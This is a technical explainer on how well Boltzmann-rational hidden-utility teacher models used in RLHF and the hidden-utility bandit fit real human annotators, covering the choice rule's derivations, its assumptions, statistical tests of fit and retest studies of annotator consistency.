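# How well hidden-utility teacher models fit real human annotation behaviour

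## What does a hidden-utility teacher model assume about an annotator?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people value from the choices they make between options. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula. For example, there is no formula for a good chatbot answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The people who make these comparisons are called annotators. Some are subject experts, and many are crowd workers. The best-known use of their labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards the answers that annotators prefer.

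Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the chatbot produces two answers. Answer A recommends cold water and blotting. Answer B is longer and friendlier, and recommends a hot wash. An annotator reads both and chooses A. The label records only that choice, not the reason for it or how much better A was. The developer wants to use a great many of these labels to build a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that scores any answer, including answers no annotator ever saw.

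To turn clicks into scores, the developer needs a model of how annotators choose what to click. The usual model assumes that the annotator assigns each answer a number, its hidden utility, which the learning system cannot observe. The annotator tends to pick the answer with the higher number but sometimes picks the other one, more often when the two numbers are close. In formal models, such an annotator is called a teacher. Whether real annotators behave this way is an empirical question, and the answer depends on exactly what the model assumes about them.

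### The choice rule

The standard version gives the probability that a teacher prefers option i to option j:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

U(i) is the hidden utility of option i, and U(i) − U(j) is the utility gap. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better option. A teacher who follows the formula is Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution from statistical mechanics with the same shape. These are the chances of picking the better option for a noisy teacher and a fairly reliable one:

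| Utility gap | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 3 | 82% | 99.8% |

With a gap of 0, both teachers choose at random. With a gap of 1, the noisy teacher picks the worse answer 38% of the time and the reliable teacher 12% of the time. With a gap of 3, the error rate falls to almost 20% for the noisy teacher and about 0.25% for the reliable one. A teacher with β = 0 chooses at random whatever the gap, and the error rate approaches zero as β increases.

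The formula depends only on the product of β and the gap. A teacher with β = 2 and a gap of 1 gives the same labels as a teacher with β = 1 and a gap of 2, so utility has no natural unit, and much applied work sets β to 1 for every annotator. For two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In their notation, each item has a positive strength π, and item i beats item j with probability π(i)/(π(i) + π(j)). Writing π as the exponential of U gives the formula above with β = 1.

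Training a reward model then means adjusting its scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to those choices. If the current scores put the chosen answer one point ahead, that comparison adds 0.31 to the total before averaging. If they put it one point behind, it adds 1.31, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The reward model learns how much better one answer is than another only through the assumed curve.

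### Where the rule comes from

There are several ways to derive the formula, and they commit their users to quite different amounts of psychology.

One route starts from an axiom that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It requires that the odds of picking one option over another not depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose a person offered tea, coffee and milk picks tea half the time and coffee a quarter of the time. The odds of tea over coffee are 2 to 1, so the same person offered only tea and coffee must pick tea two times in three. Anyone who satisfies the axiom chooses as if each option had a fixed positive weight and the chance of picking it were its share of the total weight of the options offered. Odds therefore multiply across pairs. An annotator who prefers A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at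 2 to 1 must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

Luce's Choice Axiom is a claim about how people choose, and it could be false. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes it as a constraint only on observable choice probabilities, not on what goes on in people's heads. Luce had simple decisions in mind. According to Hamilton and colleagues, he expected that in complex choices, where a person narrows the options in stages, the result would probably depend on how the options were grouped along the way. Picking between two long chatbot answers may not count as a simple decision.

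Another derivation does assume a mental process. Louis Leon Thurstone proposed in 1927 that each option produces an inner impression, equal to a fixed value plus random noise, and that the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at that moment. Bell-curve noise gives a model close to Bradley-Terry. The Boltzmann formula follows exactly if the noise instead has a Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential), a skewed curve that statisticians use for extreme values.

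The noisy impression is a psychological hypothesis, but the Gumbel curve is used mostly for convenience. Yellott proved that comparisons of pairs cannot single it out, because other noise distributions produce exactly the same pair probabilities. Only choices among three or more options can separate them. The bell curve does give different pair probabilities, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar. The Gumbel version has a closed formula with an easy gradient, which Kaufmann and colleagues consider a particularly compelling reason for its popularity. In 1967, Thompson and Singh offered an argument for it from the psychology of sensation. If a sensation is the strongest of many small stimuli, its noise tends towards the Gumbel or one of two related curves, all of which lead to Bradley-Terry, whereas if it is their average, the noise tends towards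 the bell curve. It is hard to see how either account would apply to someone comparing two paragraphs of text.

In the AI paper *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. They assume that a person's choices earn, on average, the best available reward minus some shortfall ε. Many probability distributions over the options have that average, so Jeon and colleagues select the one with maximum entropy, which builds in the least information beyond the shortfall. This gives the formula, with β falling as ε rises. They conclude that the formula models a satisficing person without further assumptions about the choice.

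The entropy derivation seems right for a single set of options, but it establishes very little for pairs. With two options of unequal utility, the average shortfall in utility is the gap times the error rate, so fixing the shortfall fixes both probabilities without the entropy principle. Any error rate between 0 and 1 fits the formula for some β, if β can be negative. The formula rules out patterns of error rates only when the modeller holds β constant across pairs, and the derivation gives no reason to do that. For example, a teacher with β = 2 and a gap of 1 has an average shortfall of about 0.12. If the same person tolerates the same shortfall on a pair with a gap of 3, the error rate is 4% and β is about 1.1. The entropy principle is also a rule for modellers who lack information, not a finding about how people choose, and Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce doubted whether it applied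 to choice at all.

Much of the formula's appeal is its simplicity. Hamilton and colleagues show that π(i)/(π(i) + π(j)) is the simplest function built from the four operations of arithmetic that meets a few obvious conditions, such as giving even odds to equal strengths. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that researchers use simple models of people mainly because they keep learning tractable.

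### The hidden-utility bandit

Standard RLHF treats all annotators as one teacher with one noise level. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) instead models several teachers, some noisier or more expensive than others. Its hidden-utility bandit (HUB) is a decision problem that includes these teachers and a set of "arms", which are options with random rewards.

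A HUB has a set of items, each with a hidden utility, and a set of arms, each of which yields items with fixed probabilities. It also has a set of Boltzmann-rational teachers, each with a β and a price per question. At each step, the agent either pulls an arm or pays to ask a teacher a question. When it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives that item's utility, but doesn't see the number. When it asks a teacher, the teacher compares two items and names one according to the formula. The agent knows every teacher's β and price from the start, but not the utilities or each arm's item probabilities. It aims to collect as much utility as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less.

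The running example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. The items are three kinds of paper, whose relevance to the student is 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory. The arms are three conferences. At ICLR, 80% of the papers are applications and the rest are theory, so their average relevance is 6.6. At ICML, 20% are applications and the rest are benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. AAAI is mostly theory and averages 3.2. Each day the system either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two kinds of paper. The professors charge nothing, but the system makes no recommendation on a day when it asks a question.

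The system has to learn how large the gaps in value between the three kinds are, as well as their order. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, they would still come first, but ICML would now beat ICLR by 5.2 to 5.0. Because the size of the gaps matters, a noisy professor can sometimes be more informative to ask than a less noisy one.

The professors have β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, which imply unusual behaviour under the formula. The professor with β = 0 chooses at random. The one with β = 0.01 prefers applications to theory only 51.7% of the time, even though that pair has the widest gap in relevance scores. The one with β = 50 would prefer benchmarks to applications less than once in 10^65 comparisons. Freedman and colleagues did not fit these values to real professors, and they say in a footnote that they also chose the relevance scores and the mix of papers arbitrarily.

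The experiments ran on 20 versions of this problem, 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run. The proposed algorithm, active teacher selection, decides at each step whether to ask a teacher and which one. It earned more discounted reward on average than algorithms that acted at random or asked questions only during a fixed opening period, and it learned the relevance scores more accurately. But the professors were simulated. Each "preference" was a random draw with the probability that the formula prescribes, and the algorithm interpreted it with the same formula and the correct β, so its model of the teachers was correct by construction. The paper's proof that even a naive learner recovers the true utilities given unlimited questions also assumes a correct model of the teachers, and a separate trial of estimating β from labels also used simulated labels.

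A second application that uses real-world numbers is a trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The items are patients' symptoms, and the arms are two vaccines and no vaccine. The "teachers" are COVID-19 tests: a symptom survey, an antigen test and an RT-PCR test. Freedman and colleagues calculated their β values (0.36, 1.32 and 2.54) from published figures on how often each test detects an infection. They based the costs on American prices, from $1.20 for a survey to $62 for RT-PCR. The case study is evidence that the framework is flexible, but it provides no evidence about annotators, because tests have no preferences to report and do not get bored.

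So the HUB results show what a developer can expect if teachers obey the rule. Freedman and colleagues do not claim that people do. They acknowledge that the formula misses nuances of human decision-making, and cite Lindner and El-Assady, who argue that a realistic model would have to let feedback vary with the person, the context and the time. They defend the formula because it captures the important fact that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, which they think probably explains its success in practice.

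### Six assumptions

If a developer replaces the simulated teacher with a person, the mathematics still applies only if six separate assumptions hold. Each can fail on its own. For example, an annotator might be perfectly consistent but judge the wrong thing.

The model assumes that the annotator has a stable utility for each option, which exists before the question is asked and stays the same from week to week. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people generally have one. They argue that people construct preferences on the spot from reasons and values, and that sometimes neither of two options is better, but they aren't equally good either. The formula can't represent this case, so an annotator who is torn between a kind answer and a frank one looks the same as an annotator who finds them equally good, and the learner records a utility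 gap near zero.

The model assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the utility gap. For any β above zero, the teacher picks the better option more than half the time, so the model excludes systematic biases, such as a preference for whichever answer appears first. Tan and colleagues list framing effects and anchoring among the known human errors of this kind. The model also excludes lapses, which are answers given without regard to the options. A teacher with β = 2 errs about once in 400 comparisons at a gap of 3. If the same teacher answers one item in ten at random, the error rate rises to about one in 20 and stays near that level however wide the gap becomes. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Paul Christiano and colleagues allowed for lapses in 2017 by assuming that annotators follow the formula 90% of the time and answer at random otherwise.

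The learner must also correctly model what the annotator is comparing. In robotics and games, annotators often watch two segments, short stretches of an agent's behaviour, and the learner usually takes the utility of a segment to be the sum of the rewards inside it, but the annotator may have been judging where the agent seemed to be heading. In Jeon and colleagues' framework, the modeller has to specify which options the person was choosing among and which behaviour each option stands for. They warn that when the learner has to guess the set of options, a wrong guess can spoil the inferred reward. In the wine example, the click on A might mean that A is more accurate, or only that it is shorter.

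The same set of utilities has to explain choices from different sets of options, which is Luce's axiom again. If a professor prefers applications to theory at 4 to 1, those odds must stay the same when benchmarks are added to the list. They must also be consistent with the professor's choices between applications and benchmarks and between theory and benchmarks.

The model assigns each teacher a single β for all topics and throughout the working day. A theorist who ranks theory papers almost without error but guesses about benchmarks does not fit this assumption, because no single β describes both behaviours. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training makes a stronger assumption, since it uses the same β for all annotators.

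Finally, a HUB assumes that all teachers share one utility function and differ only in noise and price. If two professors disagree about a pair, at least one of them has made a mistake, unless the two options are tied. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption openly and leave conflicting values to social choice theory, where they regard the problem as open. The assumption is a strong one for chatbot answers. If one annotator wants brevity and another wants warmth, both can label every pair correctly according to their own preferences, but a learner that assumes a shared utility will treat their disagreements as noise.

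## How can the fit between model and annotator be tested?

A tester can see which answer an annotator picked, but not the utilities that supposedly led to it. In the model, the picks also depend only on β times the utility gap, so more labels on the same pair can't distinguish a careless annotator who sees a large gap from a reliable one who sees a small gap.

Statisticians deal with this ambiguity by convention. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) point out that adding a constant to every score, or scaling the scores and the noise together, leaves the predictions unchanged. They therefore fix the average score at zero and the overall amount of noise at one. These choices keep the computation stable but are not findings about people.

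The same ambiguity affects what β means. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) puts a parameter in the same place in the formula and interprets it as the annotator's commitment, with 1 for the ideal annotator and 0 for one who labels at random. But a low value could equally come from ignorance, or from two answers of nearly equal quality. Comparing people is harder still because, as *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) explains, one person's unit of utility need not match another's. The HUB avoids this problem by assuming a shared utility function. Without some such assumption, it is meaningless to say that one annotator is twice as rational as another.

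### Estimating β from choices

Freedman and colleagues give a procedure for estimating β from labels. Suppose that item i is worse than item j, and let P be the probability that a teacher prefers i anyway. Rearranging the choice rule gives

1/P − 1 = exp(β(U(j) − U(i)))

and taking logarithms gives

ln(1/P − 1) = β(U(j) − U(i)).

Label counts give an estimate of P, and so of the left-hand side, which equals β times the gap. If the gap is known, dividing by it gives β. Otherwise, β can be estimated only up to an unknown scale. For example, if one professor picks the worse paper 12% of the time and another picks it 38% of the time, the left-hand side is 1.99 for the first and 0.49 for the second. The first professor's β is about four times the second's, whatever the gap is, as long as both compared the same pair and share the same utilities.

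Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure in simulation on two teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1.0. They ran a random policy for 1,000 steps, estimated both values, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger was exactly 1.0. Over 100 simulations the mean squared error was 0.061. They describe this as accurate, which seems a little generous. The rescaling makes the larger estimate correct whenever the two come out in the right order, so nearly all the error is in the smaller one. The square root of 0.061 is about 0.25, which is a large error for a true value of 0.01. The procedure can probably tell a near-random teacher from a reliable one, but it doesn't measure the near-random teacher's β with any precision.

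Even a smaller error would not have shown that the model fits people, because the simulation drew its labels from the choice rule and the procedure then inverted the same rule. Real labels would also have produced a number, even if the model did not fit them, because every P between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of β times the gap. For example, an annotator who ignores quality and picks the longer answer 88% of the time gets a value of 2 on any pair where the longer answer is also the better one, the same value as an annotator who picks the better answer 88% of the time because of its quality.

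Testing the rule requires more choice probabilities than the model has free parameters. With two options there is one probability and one gap, so the model always fits. With three options there are three probabilities but only two independent gaps, which leaves one prediction that could fail. With ten options there are 45 pairs and nine independent gaps, which leaves 36 predictions. Using several teachers adds further predictions. If the first professor's log odds are four times the second's on applications against theory, they must be four times the second's on every other pair too. The theorist who guesses about benchmarks would break that pattern.

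### Predicting held-out labels

The easiest test is to fit the model to some of the comparisons and use it to predict the labels on the rest. The usual score is cross-entropy loss. A model that gives every label a probability of 50% scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and a model that always gives the correct label 100% scores 0.

Human labels are noisy, so even a perfect model can't reach 0. Suppose that the true probability of choosing the better answer is 0.75 on every pair, and that the model knows this. It gives 75% to three labels in four and 25% to the fourth, so its average loss is

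−(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56.

This is the noise floor, the lowest expected loss any model can achieve on those labels. A model that predicts 90% for the same pairs has a loss of 0.65, not much better than guessing, although it identifies the better answer every time. Accuracy would not distinguish the two models, since both agree with 75% of the labels.

The cross-entropy loss is the noise floor plus a penalty for wrong probabilities. This penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states that training on the logistic loss minimises the divergence between the human label frequencies and the model's predictions. The floor is the same for every model tested on the same labels, so it cancels when a tester compares two of them. Cross-entropy can therefore show that a model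 with lapses predicts better than one without, but the tester must know the floor to judge whether either model describes annotators well. For example, a loss of 0.58 is nearly perfect if the floor is 0.56 but poor if the floor is 0.3.

To draw a calibration curve, the tester sorts the held-out pairs by predicted probability and checks how often annotators chose the favoured option in each band. If the model is right, they choose it about 88% of the time on pairs where the prediction was 88%. The curve can expose a wrong choice rule in a way that an average loss can't. If annotators have lapses, for instance, a logistic model fitted to their choices will tend to be overconfident on the easiest pairs. But each band is an average, so a band with a prediction of 75% looks perfectly calibrated even if half its pairs have a true probability of 60% and the other half 90%.

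Testers can also drop the logistic curve and learn the shape from the data. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) keeps one score per competitor but allows any curve on which a larger score gap never lowers the stronger competitor's chance of winning. The method alternates between adjusting the scores and adjusting the curve. It improved predictions on some real data from football, baseball and tennis, which suggests that a fixed curve can be the wrong shape, though these data are match results rather than annotations. If the free curve also predicted held-out annotation labels better, that would be evidence against the logistic shape but not against the idea that each option has a single utility.

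Some misfits are visible without a curve. The two-option formula doesn't allow for ties, but ties made up 20.4% of the 1.37 million votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots. Standard extensions of Bradley-Terry that add one parameter for ties had errors of more than 10% on those outcomes. Letting the tendency to tie vary between chatbots cut the errors by two orders of magnitude.

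### Repeated labels and the noise floor

To find the noise floor, a tester has to label some pairs more than once. Suppose that each label on a pair independently favours answer A with probability p. Two labels agree if both favour A, which has probability p × p, or if both favour B, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of agreement is therefore

p² + (1 − p)².

If two annotators independently label a binary question, and each gives the majority answer with probability p = 0.75, their labels agree 62.5% of the time. Only 25% of labels give the minority answer, so a 37.5% disagreement rate does not mean that 37.5% of labels are mistakes.

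The agreement rate can also distinguish datasets that have the same overall share of majority answers. For example, the majority answer might get 75% of the labels on average in each of two datasets. If every pair in the first dataset splits 75 to 25, the noise floor is 0.56 and the agreement rate is 62.5%. If half the pairs in the second are unanimous and half are toss-ups, the noise floor is 0.35 and the agreement rate is 75%. For a given agreement rate, the floor is highest when all pairs are equally hard and lowest when every pair is either unanimous or a toss-up.

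These two extremes are fairly close together, so the agreement rate is a useful guide to the floor on the loss. Freedman and colleagues cite three RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed on 23% to 37% of comparisons. If those labels were independent draws from one pool, the floor would be between 0.32 and 0.39 at a disagreement rate of 23%, and between 0.51 and 0.56 at 37%. A reward model with a loss of 0.55 would therefore be close to the floor at the higher rate but well above it at the lower one.

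The floor depends on whose labels the tester repeats. Labels from different people reflect differences in taste, so the floor for the pool can be high even if each person is perfectly consistent. Asking the same person twice isolates that person's own noise, but someone who remembers and repeats their first answer will look more reliable than they are. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, adds that retesting takes time and money, and that the longer session can make annotators more careless as they tire and relax their standards.

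An agreement rate alone can't rule out the hidden-utility model, because any rate from 50% to 100% matches some probability of choosing one response over the other. Repeated items can test the model if something that shouldn't matter under it, such as the order of the responses, changes between repeats. If annotators choose A 80% of the time when it appears first and 60% of the time when it appears second, no single utility gap between A and B fits both rates. Choice rates can be compared in the same way between morning and evening sessions, or between labels collected a month apart.

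### Three options at a time

The most direct tests of a common utility scale use a closed set of comparisons, in which people compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time each, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires, under the same condition, that the percentage choosing A over C be at least as high as the larger of the other two percentages. The logistic model is stricter than both because it fixes the percentage choosing A over C exactly. The log odds of choosing A over C must equal the sum of the log odds for the other two pairs.

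Suppose a tester collects 100 labels on each pair, and A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time, and A beats C 75% of the time.

| Requirement | What it implies for A against C | Does 75% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Yes |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 73% | Yes |
| Logistic model | 88% | No |
| Thurstone's bell-curve model | 89% | No |

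The log odds for 73% are ln(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, so the logistic model predicts log odds of 1.99 for A against C, or 88%. The observed 75% has log odds of 1.10, which is 0.89 lower than predicted.

Sampling error could explain some of this discrepancy. The variance of an estimated log odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of labels, which gives 0.051 for each of the first two pairs and 0.053 for the third. These sum to 0.155, so the standard error of the discrepancy is the square root, 0.39, and the observed value is about 2.3 standard errors from zero. If the logistic model were true, a discrepancy at least that large in either direction would occur about 2.4% of the time. With 50 labels per pair and the same percentages, the same discrepancy would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero, which most statisticians would not count as evidence against the model.

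So the tester has fairly good evidence against the logistic model and no evidence against either form of transitivity. (The evidence for strong transitivity is thin, however, since 75% and 73% are well within sampling error of each other.)

Such a rejection doesn't show that annotators lack utilities. They would produce almost exactly these percentages if they answered half the items at random and, on the other half, followed the logistic rule with gaps wide enough that they chose A over B and B over C about 96% of the time. In that case, only the assumption about errors would be wrong. A crowd could also produce nearly the same pattern without any errors. If three quarters of its members always rank A above B above C, and the rest always rank them in the reverse order, all three percentages are 75%. Each person then has a consistent utility scale, but the crowd as a whole does not behave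 like a single logistic teacher. To find out which explanation is right, a tester has to record who gave each label.

With many options, checking triples one at a time becomes unreliable. Ten options contain 120 triples, and at the usual 5% threshold about six of them would look inconsistent by chance. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, instead add up the squared gaps between the observed and fitted results on every pair, giving more weight to pairs with more comparisons. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, their test detected a planted inconsistency among four items 82% of the time, compared with 8% for Kendall and Smith's classic 1940 test, which counts circular triads. Part of the advantage comes from using the size of each win, since a version of the older test that also used it reached 50%. Annotators' clicks usually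 don't record the size of a win. Singh and Davidov sketch a Bradley-Terry version for win-or-lose data and report encouraging preliminary experiments, but they consider a better test for large, sparse sets of such data an open problem.

They also prove that the test has no power when the comparisons form no loops. If annotators have compared only A with B, B with C and C with D, some set of scores will match all three results exactly. They warn that lack of fit does not necessarily mean that preferences are circular, as the worked triple shows.

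Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, find that a few labels per pair can be enough if there are many options. The smallest departure from the model that their test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is now the number of options and k the number of comparisons per pair. They also treat "i against j" and "j against i" as different comparisons, so home advantage in sport counts as a departure, as would an annotator's preference for whichever answer appears first. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) extends the approach to other choice curves that the tester specifies in advance, such as one based on the bell curve.

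Checking a single annotator's choices for circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, is a weaker test of the model than it may appear. An annotator who flips a coin once for each pair in a triple passes 75% of the time, because six of the eight outcomes are transitive. Amidei therefore considers the check unsuitable when annotators must pick a winner. If they can declare ties, guessing passes only 48% of the time. An occasional circle doesn't refute the model either, because an annotator who follows the logistic rule, with a 73% chance of preferring A to B and the same chance of preferring B to C, would produce a circle in about 13% of such triples.

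### Evidence in favour of transitivity

Most tests of transitivity take it as the null hypothesis, the claim that a test assumes until the data make it implausible. This suits a researcher who wants to show that people are intransitive, as some psychologists have, but it is much less useful to a developer who wants reassurance that a ranking of the options exists. If the test fails to reject transitivity, people may be transitive, or there may have been too few labels to show that they aren't, so the model is more likely to pass when the developer collects fewer labels.

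*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, September 2026) reversed the two hypotheses. The null is that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so a rejection is positive evidence that it holds. The test compares the likelihood of the labels under the best-fitting choice probabilities overall with their likelihood under the best-fitting intransitive ones. The statistic T is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the first likelihood to the second. When T is large, every intransitive set of probabilities fits badly. The test rejects the null at the 5% level when T exceeds about 4.23.

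The intransitive explanation that best fits the worked triple is that the true figure for A against C is 50% and the observed 75% was luck. (Toyoda counts a tie on the last pair as a failure when the other two pairs have clear winners.) With 100 labels, that much luck is very unlikely, and T is about 26. The test therefore rejects intransitivity decisively, on the same data that count against the logistic model. It would still have rejected intransitivity if A had beaten C 61 times out of 100, but not 60. With roughly the same percentages and a tenth of the labels, T would be about 2.6 and the developer could conclude nothing, so a shortage of labels makes it harder for the model to pass this test, not easier.

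The critical value does not depend on the number of options. But T is the smallest value across all triples, so three answers of nearly equal quality are enough to prevent a rejection. An earlier procedure in the same direction, by Haddenhorst and colleagues (2021), requires that no pair be close to 50/50. When Toyoda simulated data that broke this condition, the earlier procedure's false rejection rate rose well above 5%, while the new test's stayed close to 5%.

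The new test requires the same number of independent labels on every pair. Toyoda's simulations used between 100 and 900 per pair, and with 15 options, even 100 per pair comes to 10,500 labels. Toyoda leaves sparse data and strong transitivity to future work. A rejection means that the options can be put in order, perhaps with ties, but it does not establish the size of the gaps or the shape of the choice curve, both of which a HUB agent needs to choose between arms.

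### Teaching annotators a known reward

An experimenter can also supply the utility, so that it is no longer hidden. Participants learn the rules of a game, including how many points each event is worth, and then compare segments of play. The experimenter knows the points in every segment and can calculate the gap in utility between any two. That gap is the missing quantity in Freedman and colleagues' formula, and knowing it lets the experimenter separate β from the scale of utility, at least if participants accept the points as their own measure of value.

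A game with fixed points also makes participants easier to compare. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, extending a result by Craig Boutilier, show that ratings from different people can be combined if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the number each one gets. Such a game has an agreed best outcome, unlike open-ended tasks such as story writing.

When the utility gaps are known, a tester can plot the error rate against the gap and see whether it follows the logistic curve, levels off, or depends on something else. The tester can also compare theories of what people judge in a segment, such as the reward collected in it or the regret, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. But even if the model fits choices based on points that an experimenter assigned, it may not fit participants' own views about kindness or clarity, for which they may have no stable utility.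 A poor fit is also hard to interpret, because participants may have misunderstood the points.

### One label per pair

Most of these tests need data that developers rarely collect. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), records in a preference dataset usually contain a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. If each pair is labelled only once, there are no repeated labels for measuring noise, and if each response appears in only one comparison, there are no loops of comparisons for testing consistency.

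| Test | Labels needed | Possible with one label per pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models by held-out loss | Any held-out comparisons | Yes |
| Calibration curve | Many pairs in each band of predictions | Yes |
| Noise floor | At least two independent labels on a sample of pairs | No |
| Transitivity and additivity of choice probabilities | Several labels on each pair in a loop | Mostly no |
| Toyoda's test | The same large number on every pair | No |
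| Known reward | Comparisons from a purpose-built experiment | Yes, by pooling pairs with similar gaps |

Singh and Davidov show that a test can work with one comparison per pair when annotators have compared a large set of options in many combinations, but only if the tester knows how noisy the comparisons are or which items might be inconsistent. Separate prompts with two responses each don't form such a set.

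Held-out loss is also harder to interpret on these data. If a developer could freely assign each response its own utility, the model would fit every label perfectly by putting the chosen response far ahead of the other. The neural network prevents this because it has to score new responses using patterns from old ones. A poor held-out score may therefore mean that the choice rule is wrong, or that the network is too small or has seen too few examples.

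Some datasets contain rankings of several responses, but these cannot reveal circular preferences. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, including loops such as A against B, B against C and C against A, and the order of the ranking makes those pairs consistent. Chatbot Arena has repeated votes on each pair, about 400 in the data that Ameli and colleagues used. However, each pair consists of two chatbots, and the votes come from many people judging different answers to different prompts. A good fit would show that chatbots have stable average win rates, but not that any one voter chooses by the logistic rule.

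## Do annotators give the same answer when asked again?

The hidden-utility model doesn't predict that people will always repeat themselves. It predicts how often they will change their answer on each pair. The chance of getting the same answer twice rises with β times the utility gap:

| β × utility gap | Picks the better option | Gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
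| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% |

An annotator who reverses four answers in ten on close pairs is consistent with the model. Reversals are evidence against it only if they are common when one option is clearly better, or if they depend on how the question was worded, which option came first, or what day it was.

### Repeated comparisons

Some of the best data on repeated choices come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which people online chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people, who answered 60 of these questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled. Participants gave their own usual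 answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three contested pairs. At that lower rate, two answers from the same person to the same contested pair would match roughly three times in four.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to estimate a utility gap for every pair. On the contested pairs, people with wider gaps gave more stable answers (the rank correlation was 0.54). The model predicts this pattern, but the test was partly circular because the fit included the repeated questions. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem by estimating the gaps only from questions they did not repeat. They followed 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on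 average, and again they did so more often when the estimated gap was small. These figures may slightly overstate how consistent crowd workers are in general, because the 404 were those of the 1,410 participants who finished at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

Haste, lapses and slips of the mouse don't seem to explain the changed answers. In the earlier study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one contested pair. A pop-up also asked them to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time.

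Retests of chatbot comparisons are harder to find, and smaller. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants made 75 repeat judgements without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If all the pairs were equally hard, that rate would imply that each person picked the answer they usually prefer about 80% of the time.

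Agreement was 73.9% for the 46 judgements where the first verdict was "much better" and 58.6% for the 29 where it was "slightly better". The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. Even the 73.9% is low for the model, because a reliable teacher with a wide utility gap should almost never change sides. Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same", which this measure counts as disagreement, but that does not remove the difficulty. Perhaps "much better" is a poor guide to the size of the gap, or perhaps the participants' view of the answers had shifted in three days. The researchers responded by training their reward model only on the "much better" labels, which left 291 of 673 preferences.

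### Drift between sessions

Repeating the same questions at different intervals can distinguish noise from drift. If a person's utilities are fixed and only the noise varies, their answers should agree as well across sessions ten days apart as across sessions one day apart. If agreement falls as the interval grows, the utilities or β must be changing.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's 60 answers in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. Agreement beyond chance fell with time; the correlation was weak (−0.12) but statistically significant, and people varied a good deal. The 147 participants who were steady by both of the study's measures relied more and more on whichever feature mattered most to them, perhaps because they were getting tired or working out what they thought. Another 153, unsteady by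 both measures, kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. For these participants, a model trained on one session's answers was usually less accurate the further ahead it predicted.

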